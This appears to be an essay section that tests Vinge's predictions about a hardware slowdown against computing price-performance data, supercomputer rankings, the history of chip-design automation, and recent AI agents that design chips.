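Price-performance figures offer more evidence of a slowdown in the early 2000s. The economist Nordhaus estimated in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* that the computing power a dollar bought, after inflation, grew about 2.1-fold a year from 1985 to 1995 and 1.8-fold a year from 1995 to 2006. Coyle and Hampton extended his approach using prices and test scores for individual processors. In their estimates, a dollar bought 57 per cent more computation each year from 2000 to 2005, 23 per cent more from 2005 to 2015, and only 3 per cent more from 2015 to 2022.

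Coyle and Hampton conclude that the fall in the cost of computing slowed only from the mid-2010s, but their figures for processors show a sharp slowdown after 2005. Their conclusion fits a narrower measure, the number of tasks a multi-core chip can complete in a given time, which kept growing at its earlier rate until about 2015. Thompson's figures for performance per dollar also show the slowdown starting earlier, with gains of 48 per cent a year until 2004, then 29 per cent until 2008 and 8 per cent until 2013.

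Graphics processors improved faster. Coyle and Hampton's estimates imply that performance per dollar rose by 39 per cent a year from 2006 to 2015 and 21 per cent a year from 2015 to 2022. The table compares these trends and includes a recent figure for AI chips.

| Curve | Before 2000 | About 2000–2005 | Since | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock speed | 32% a year (1985–2002) | 3 GHz in 2002, 3.8 GHz in 2004 | about 4 GHz in 2018 | Stopped |
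| Single-core performance | 52% a year | 52% to 2003, then 23% | 12% (2011–15), 4% (2015–18) | Slowed |
| Transistors on the largest chips | doubling every 2 years | doubling every 2 years | doubling every 2 years (to 2020) | Continued |
| Fastest supercomputer | about 80% a year | about 100% (1999–2008) | about 53% (2008–26) | Slowed |
| TOP500 total | about 80% a year | about 80% (to 2002) | about 59% (2002–26) | Slowed |
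| Price-performance, ordinary processors | 110% a year (1985–95, whole computers) | 57% | 23% (2005–15), 3% (2015–22) | Slowed |
| Price-performance, graphics and AI chips | not in use for general computing | not in use for general computing | 39% (2006–15), 21% (2015–22), 49% (2023–25) | Continued |

Only clock speed almost stopped increasing. Clock speed and single-core performance fit Vinge's date best, because both departed from their earlier trends between 2002 and 2004.

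### Better chips and bigger budgets

Most of the recent growth in the computing used to train leading language models comes from larger budgets. *Trends in AI* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that this computing has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while the cost of training has grown 3.5-fold a year. The amount of computing a dollar buys has therefore grown by roughly 40 per cent a year.

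Epoch AI also measured performance per dollar directly, by dividing the combined peak performance of the AI chips sold in each quarter by what buyers spent on them. It rose by about 49 per cent a year from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, with a plausible range of 36 to 66 per cent. It hardly moved until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Three years with one big jump would be weak evidence of a trend on their own, but a longer comparison gives the same rate. Nvidia's GB300, which went on sale in 2025, delivers about 37 times the performance per dollar of its P100 of 2016, which is also about 49 per cent a year.

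This matches the 48 per cent that Thompson gives for ordinary processors in the decade to 2004. Only chips that do a narrow range of calculations have kept up the old rate of improvement, and only in the peak speeds on their specification sheets.

Over the same three years, quarterly spending on the chips in Epoch's data rose 16-fold in constant dollars, from about $4 billion to $60 billion, while performance per dollar rose 2.5-fold. Buyers therefore acquired about 40 times as much computing power per quarter, and higher spending contributed far more to this increase than better chips did. The world's AI computing power would have grown very quickly even if chips had stopped improving in 2023.

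Conversely, a list of computers can change little while chips improve. TOP500 (2026) announced on 16 November that its latest edition had only 27 new systems, by a wide margin the fewest ever. The top ten had not changed since June. *Самый скучный TOP500 за всю историю, но с небольшим китайским сюрпризом* (2026), from the Russian trade site ServerNews, called it the most boring list in history and gave the combined speed as 19.57 exaflop/s (billion gigaflop/s), only 4.4 per cent more than six months earlier. In the previous six months, the combined speed had risen 25 per cent, from 14.99 to 18.73 exaflop/s, according to TOP500's *Highlights* (2026). More than half of that rise came from a single new machine, China's LineShine.

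A levelling off in these numbers would be weak evidence of a stall in chip performance, because most of the newest chips are going elsewhere. Shilov (2026), in *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown*, points to AI data centres that are taking the new hardware. Their owners need not submit a Linpack result, and The Next Platform (2025) notes that even some big scientific centres choose not to. Buyers in 2026 want more fast machines than ever, unlike those in Vinge's 2007 scenario, and their demand has left traditional supercomputer centres with fewer.

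### The machines of 1993 and 2026

The most pessimistic guess at the 1992 workshop was that the brain was ten billion times as powerful as the largest computers. We can now see how much of that gap hardware has closed.

LineShine, which has led the TOP500 since June 2026, runs Linpack at 2.198 exaflop/s. This is about 37 million times the speed the CM-5 reached 33 years earlier on the same benchmark and at the same 64-bit precision. Speed therefore doubled every 16 months on average, faster than the 18 months people often quoted in the early 1990s.

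The specifications in TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) and TOP500's *CM-5/1024* make it possible to split the gain into four parts:

- the clock is 48 times faster, at 1.55 gigahertz against 32 megahertz;
- each core does about 56 times as much arithmetic per step;
- each processor has 304 cores instead of one;
- the machine has about 45,000 processors instead of 1,024, or 44 times as many.

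These factors multiply to about 37 million. The first three reflect better processors and account for a factor of about 830,000, or 51 per cent a year. The last, a factor of 44, came from buying more processors. So in supercomputers, unlike in recent AI spending, most of the long-run gain came from better chips. Higher clock speeds can have contributed very little since 2004, because LineShine's processors run at less than half the speed of that year's fastest Pentium 4.

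At 64-bit precision, the fastest machine on the list is still about 270 times too slow to close a gap of ten billion. At the rate of growth since 2008, closing it would take another 13 years.

Epoch AI estimates that the largest AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. Each H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so the site could in theory do about 1.5 × 10²¹. That is about 11 billion times the CM-5's theoretical peak of 131 gigaflop/s, slightly more than the whole gap.

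But 16-bit numbers carry only three or four decimal digits, and arithmetic on them is much easier. If we weight each operation by its number of bits, as Epoch does when it compares chips, the factor falls to about three billion. Even this may be too high. El Capitan, the American machine in second place on the TOP500, scores 9.2 times higher on a benchmark that lets it do much of the work at lower precision. Dividing the unweighted factor by 9.2 would make Colossus 2 just over a billion times as fast as the CM-5.

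The right figure depends on what the machine is for. Simulating a nuclear explosion requires the long numbers, but artificial neural networks run well on short ones, so the larger factors may be the fairer measure of progress towards a brain. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to reach the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028, about two and a half times the capacity of Colossus 2.

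## Whether the automation of chip design fell short

Heat stopped clock speeds from rising, but the cause Vinge had named was an inability to automate the design of better chips. Design tools did fall behind during the 1990s, and the chip industry worried about it in much the same terms as Vinge. Designers got round the problem mostly by designing less of each chip from scratch.

### From specification to layout

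A chip design starts as a specification and ends as a layout, a drawing of every transistor and wire that the factory will make. *Limitations and Challenges of Computer-Aided Design Technology for CMOS VLSI* (Bryant, Cheng and colleagues, 2001) describes the usual process for turning one into the other. The main elements of that process had not changed since the late 1980s, so designers were already using it when Vinge wrote in 1993.

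| Step | What it produces | Who did it in 1993 |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | What the chip must do, and limits on its cost, speed and power | People |
| Architecture | A division into parts, such as processors and memories | People |
| Register-transfer description | Code stating how data moves between storage elements at each tick of the clock | People |
| Logic synthesis | A network of logic gates that behaves as the code describes | Software |
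| Placement and routing | A position for every gate and a path for every wire | Mostly software |
| Checking | Evidence that the design works | Software ran the tests, people wrote and judged them |

People still had to inspect some chip layout by eye. In his half of Spencer and Seitz's *Engines of Progress* (1997), the chip designer Charles Seitz described people at Intel and Motorola studying pieces of a layout on their screens. At the scale of the piece he showed, a whole chip would have filled 6,400 pages.

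Checking was the hardest step to automate. An adder for two 32-bit numbers, one of the simpler parts of a processor, has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, and a computer that tried 100 billion of them a second would need almost six years. Engineers therefore test only a sample of inputs. According to Bryant and colleagues, companies kept several hundred computers running simulations continuously, and typically employed more people to check a chip than to design it. They could not reliably tell when they had checked enough, so most stopped once they had found few new errors for a while. In 1994, Intel had to recall its Pentium processor, which cost it $475 million, because the chip made slight errors in fewer than one in a billion divisions.

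Bryant and colleagues also asked whether design tools face any fundamental limit, and found perhaps one. Nobody knows an efficient way to find the best possible arrangement of millions of gates, so the tools, like human designers, have to use a good one instead.

### The design productivity gap

Within a few years of Vinge's talk, the industry was calling this problem the "design productivity crisis". William Spencer of SEMATECH, a research consortium of American chipmakers, described it in the other half of *Engines of Progress*. Chip complexity was growing by about 60 per cent a year and a designer's output by about 20 per cent. After ten years at those rates, a chip would be about 110 times as complex and a designer about 6 times as productive, so each new chip would need about 18 times as many designers. Spencer saw "no complete solution".

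The size of the gap depends heavily on the growth rate assumed for chip complexity. Commonly quoted annual rates of 58 per cent for complexity and 21 per cent for design productivity give 97-fold and 7-fold growth over ten years, a gap of about 14-fold. Foster (2013), in *Why the design productivity gap never happened*, gives SEMATECH's 1997 warning as 40 per cent for manufacturing and 20 per cent for design, which implies a gap of less than 5-fold over the same period. The lower complexity rate matches Moore's law, since doubling every two years means growing by 41 per cent a year.

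Spencer also warned that the whole industry would stall in the first decade of the twenty-first century, the same decade Vinge had picked, though he ended by predicting that all his predictions were wrong. Unlike Vinge, he attributed the stall to the decline of industrial laboratories such as Bell Labs, which had invented most of the technology for making chips.

Part of the difficulty was that synthesis software has to choose gates before anyone knows how long the wires between them will be, so it relied on statistical estimates of wire length. These worked while the gates caused most of the delay. As transistors shrank, the wires caused more of the delay, the estimates became unreliable, and a design that looked fast enough after synthesis could turn out too slow after layout.

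The International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS) was a joint forecast of what chipmakers would need over the next fifteen years. Its design chapter, ITRS's *Design* (2001), called the cost of design "the greatest threat" to continued progress and described many gaps in design technology as crises. ITRS's *Design* (2007) repeated the warning about cost.

The 2001 chapter also comes close to Vinge's later ideas about software. It puts software at 80 per cent of the cost of developing embedded systems, the computers inside other products. A footnote cites a 1998 article by T. Claasen, "The Logarithmic Law of Usefulness", for the observation that a system's value rises in a straight line while its transistor count rises exponentially. Vinge proposed almost the same relation between software and hardware that year and called it Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law.

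People who built chips therefore shared Vinge's concern about design at the time he had named. But Foster wrote in 2013 that "the industry never felt the effects" of the gap.

### How designers kept up

One reason is that designers' output grew faster than the warnings assumed. For the 2001 roadmap, the research firm Gartner Dataquest estimated that a designer produced 4,000 logic gates a year in 1990 and 91,000 in 2001, an increase of 33 per cent a year. If the number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years, it rose 45-fold in that time while output per designer rose 23-fold, so the number of designers needed for each chip would only have doubled.

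These estimates are rough. For 1999, a Japanese working group put a designer's output at more than six times Dataquest's figure.

Dataquest also divided the improvement among five innovations, which makes it possible to see how much of it came from automation:

- reusing existing circuit blocks multiplied output by about 6.2;
- better software for layout, and later for the whole route from synthesis to layout, multiplied it by about 2.3;
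- "tall-thin" engineers, who each handle more stages of the work, multiplied it by about 1.6.

Most of the gain thus came from reusing designs. A company can buy or keep a block of up to a million gates and use it in many different chips. Automation contributed, because software can synthesize a block written as register-transfer code again when the factory changes its process. But in the 1990s a person still had to think up the block.

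ITRS used the same figures to estimate what design would have cost without the five innovations. In 2001, designing a low-power chip with three million logic gates for a handheld organiser cost about $15 million. With the methods of 1990, it would have cost about $342 million, because it would have taken a year's work from 750 designers instead of 33. ITRS concluded that if such innovations stopped, design would soon become too expensive or chips would have to do less.

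This is about the closest anyone came to measuring the world Vinge imagined, and it supports the mechanism he proposed. If design methods had stopped improving in the early 1990s, hardware would have run into serious trouble around 2000. But Vinge was wrong to suppose that methods would stop improving unless machines learned to think. The 2001 roadmap called for output per designer to rise by 36 per cent a year until 2016, only slightly faster than before, and ITRS's *Design* (2009) credited new tools with keeping design costs under control.

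Reuse kept growing. Semiconductor Engineering's *Productivity Keeping Pace With Complexity* describes a chip with 60 blocks, of which engineers reuse 70 per cent, up from about half. They also organise the rest in layers, so that what was once a complete chip becomes one block in a larger part. An engineer on the top layer works with a few dozen large blocks and leaves their details to others.

Repetition saves even more design work than reuse. When heat ended the rise in clock speeds, manufacturers turned to parallel chips, which need less design work for their size. Engineers design a core only once, however many copies go on the chip, and the same is true of the arithmetic units in a graphics processor. The change therefore eased the shortage of design effort that Vinge had expected to end the rise in clock speeds.

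Memory is the most repetitive structure on a chip, and designers can use it to fill space when they have no time to design logic for it. An ITRS projection shows what happens if designer output rises by only 42 per cent with each generation of manufacturing technology. If the number of transistors doubles each time and the team stays the same size, a team that could fill a whole chip with logic can fill only 18 per cent of a chip five generations later, and memory takes up the rest. Such a chip still improves, but mostly at holding data close to the processor.

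Companies also hired more people. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, found that doubling the density of chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. They estimated that research productivity in the industry falls by 6.8 per cent a year, according to The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017). At that rate, the number of researchers needed to keep Moore's law going doubles about every ten years.

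Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects that this is hardly surprising. Chips had gone through about 25 doublings since the early 1970s, making them some 32 million times as dense, and there is no reason to expect the next doubling to be as easy as the first. That seems right, but it does not help Vinge's critics much, because people did have to work harder for each improvement, as he expected, and no workforce can double every ten years forever. He misjudged how long the industry could afford to keep expanding its workforce. Much of this research also concerned materials and manufacturing, which he had not mentioned, rather than circuit design.

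### Memory cells stopped shrinking first

In his 2007 talk, Vinge repeated that simple, regular structures such as data storage would stagnate last. This makes sense if complexity is the obstacle, because engineers design one memory cell and repeat it millions of times. The prediction can therefore help distinguish a shortage of design effort from a physical limit.

On the most advanced chips, the reverse has happened. In the 5-nanometre process of TSMC, the largest contract chipmaker, a high-density memory cell measures 0.021 square micrometres. The cell is the same size in N3E, a later 3-nanometre process, although N3E packs logic much more tightly than the 5-nanometre process.

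A shortage of designers cannot explain why SRAM cells have shrunk more slowly than logic, because a cell typically has only six transistors and takes few people to lay out. The usual explanation is physical. Very small transistors differ slightly from one another, and a cell whose transistors match poorly may fail to hold its bit. Logic can tolerate more variation, and designers have more freedom to rearrange it.

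Vinge was writing about data storage in general, and the memory on a processor is only one kind. The immediate cause in his 2007 scenario was also falling demand. Still, processor memory is the most regular structure on the chip and has been among the first to stop shrinking, which is hard to explain if complexity holds hardware back.

### AI agents as chip designers

Reuse and repetition postponed Vinge's underlying question of whether machines can take over the parts of design that people still do. The survey *The Dawn of Agentic EDA* (2025) includes an early attempt, Google's AlphaChip of 2021, which learned by trial and error to place the blocks of a chip. Specialists have argued ever since about whether it did better than existing placement software. Either way, software already did placement in 1993.

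Agents built on large language models now also attempt the earlier steps. Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026) report in *Design Conductor* that their agent turned a 219-word list of requirements into a finished processor layout in 12 hours, with no human help. It wrote the register-transfer code and the tests, found its own bugs and ran the layout tools. The processor would run at 1.48 gigahertz and perform roughly like a cheap Intel laptop chip from 2011.

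This is a step up the table, since the agent did work that every chip company gave to people in 1993. The case was also favourable, because the processor used RISC-V, a public standard, and the agent could check its design against an existing simulator that gives the right answer for every instruction. A new kind of chip has no such simulator. *Design Conductor 2.0* (2026) acknowledges that the first version reasoned poorly about architecture and timing and needed a very precise specification. It reports that the new version took 80 hours to design an accelerator for running AI models.

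Agents do worse on benchmarks than in demonstrations that developers choose themselves. *IC-Atlas* (Wong, 2026) tested six agents on taking 24 digital and 9 analog circuits from specification to layout, and separate software checked whether the layouts worked. Across 396 attempts, 25 per cent of the digital designs and 35 per cent of the analog ones passed. Agents lost track of how a choice at one stage affects another, abandoned versions that had worked, and failed to repair faults even after diagnosing them. The successful runs, however, improved substantially on their starting designs.

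Nvidia and ChipAgents, a start-up that sells AI tools for chip design, released a harder test in October 2026. The Information's *Nvidia and ChipAgents Launch Evaluation For AI-Powered Chip Design* reports that the best agent, which used Anthropic's Fable 5.1, scored 16.6 per cent. Wallstreetcn's *报道：英伟达、ChipAgents推出AI芯片设计评测* adds that the test covers the full design process, which ChipAgents says makes it harder than earlier ones. Anthropic has since released a stronger model, so the score is probably out of date.

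Companies that sell design software are more confident. Synopsys plans to release seven specialised agents by the end of 2026 (Downing, 2026, *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI*). Its rivals Cadence and Siemens offer agents too. But Downing points out in *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026* (2026) that the three companies mean different things by "autonomous", and that older tools still check the work of all their agents. This arrangement is sensible because a language model can propose a circuit and conventional software can check whether it meets its timing requirements.

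The boldest claim, from Huxiu's *RSI 的新闭环* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, is that AI is cutting the time needed to design a chip from 18–24 months to less than a year. Its main example is Jalapeño, a chip for running AI models, which OpenAI and Broadcom got ready for manufacture in about nine months. Broadcom has designed custom chips for many years, so one quick project does not show how much AI contributed. "RSI" in the title stands for recursive self-improvement, I. J. Good's loop of machines designing better machines. That loop still depends heavily on engineers, who are scarce. Huxiu puts the industry's spending on design labour at more than $80 billion a year, and reports that about 53 per cent of chip companies have trouble finding engineers who can use the most advanced design tools.
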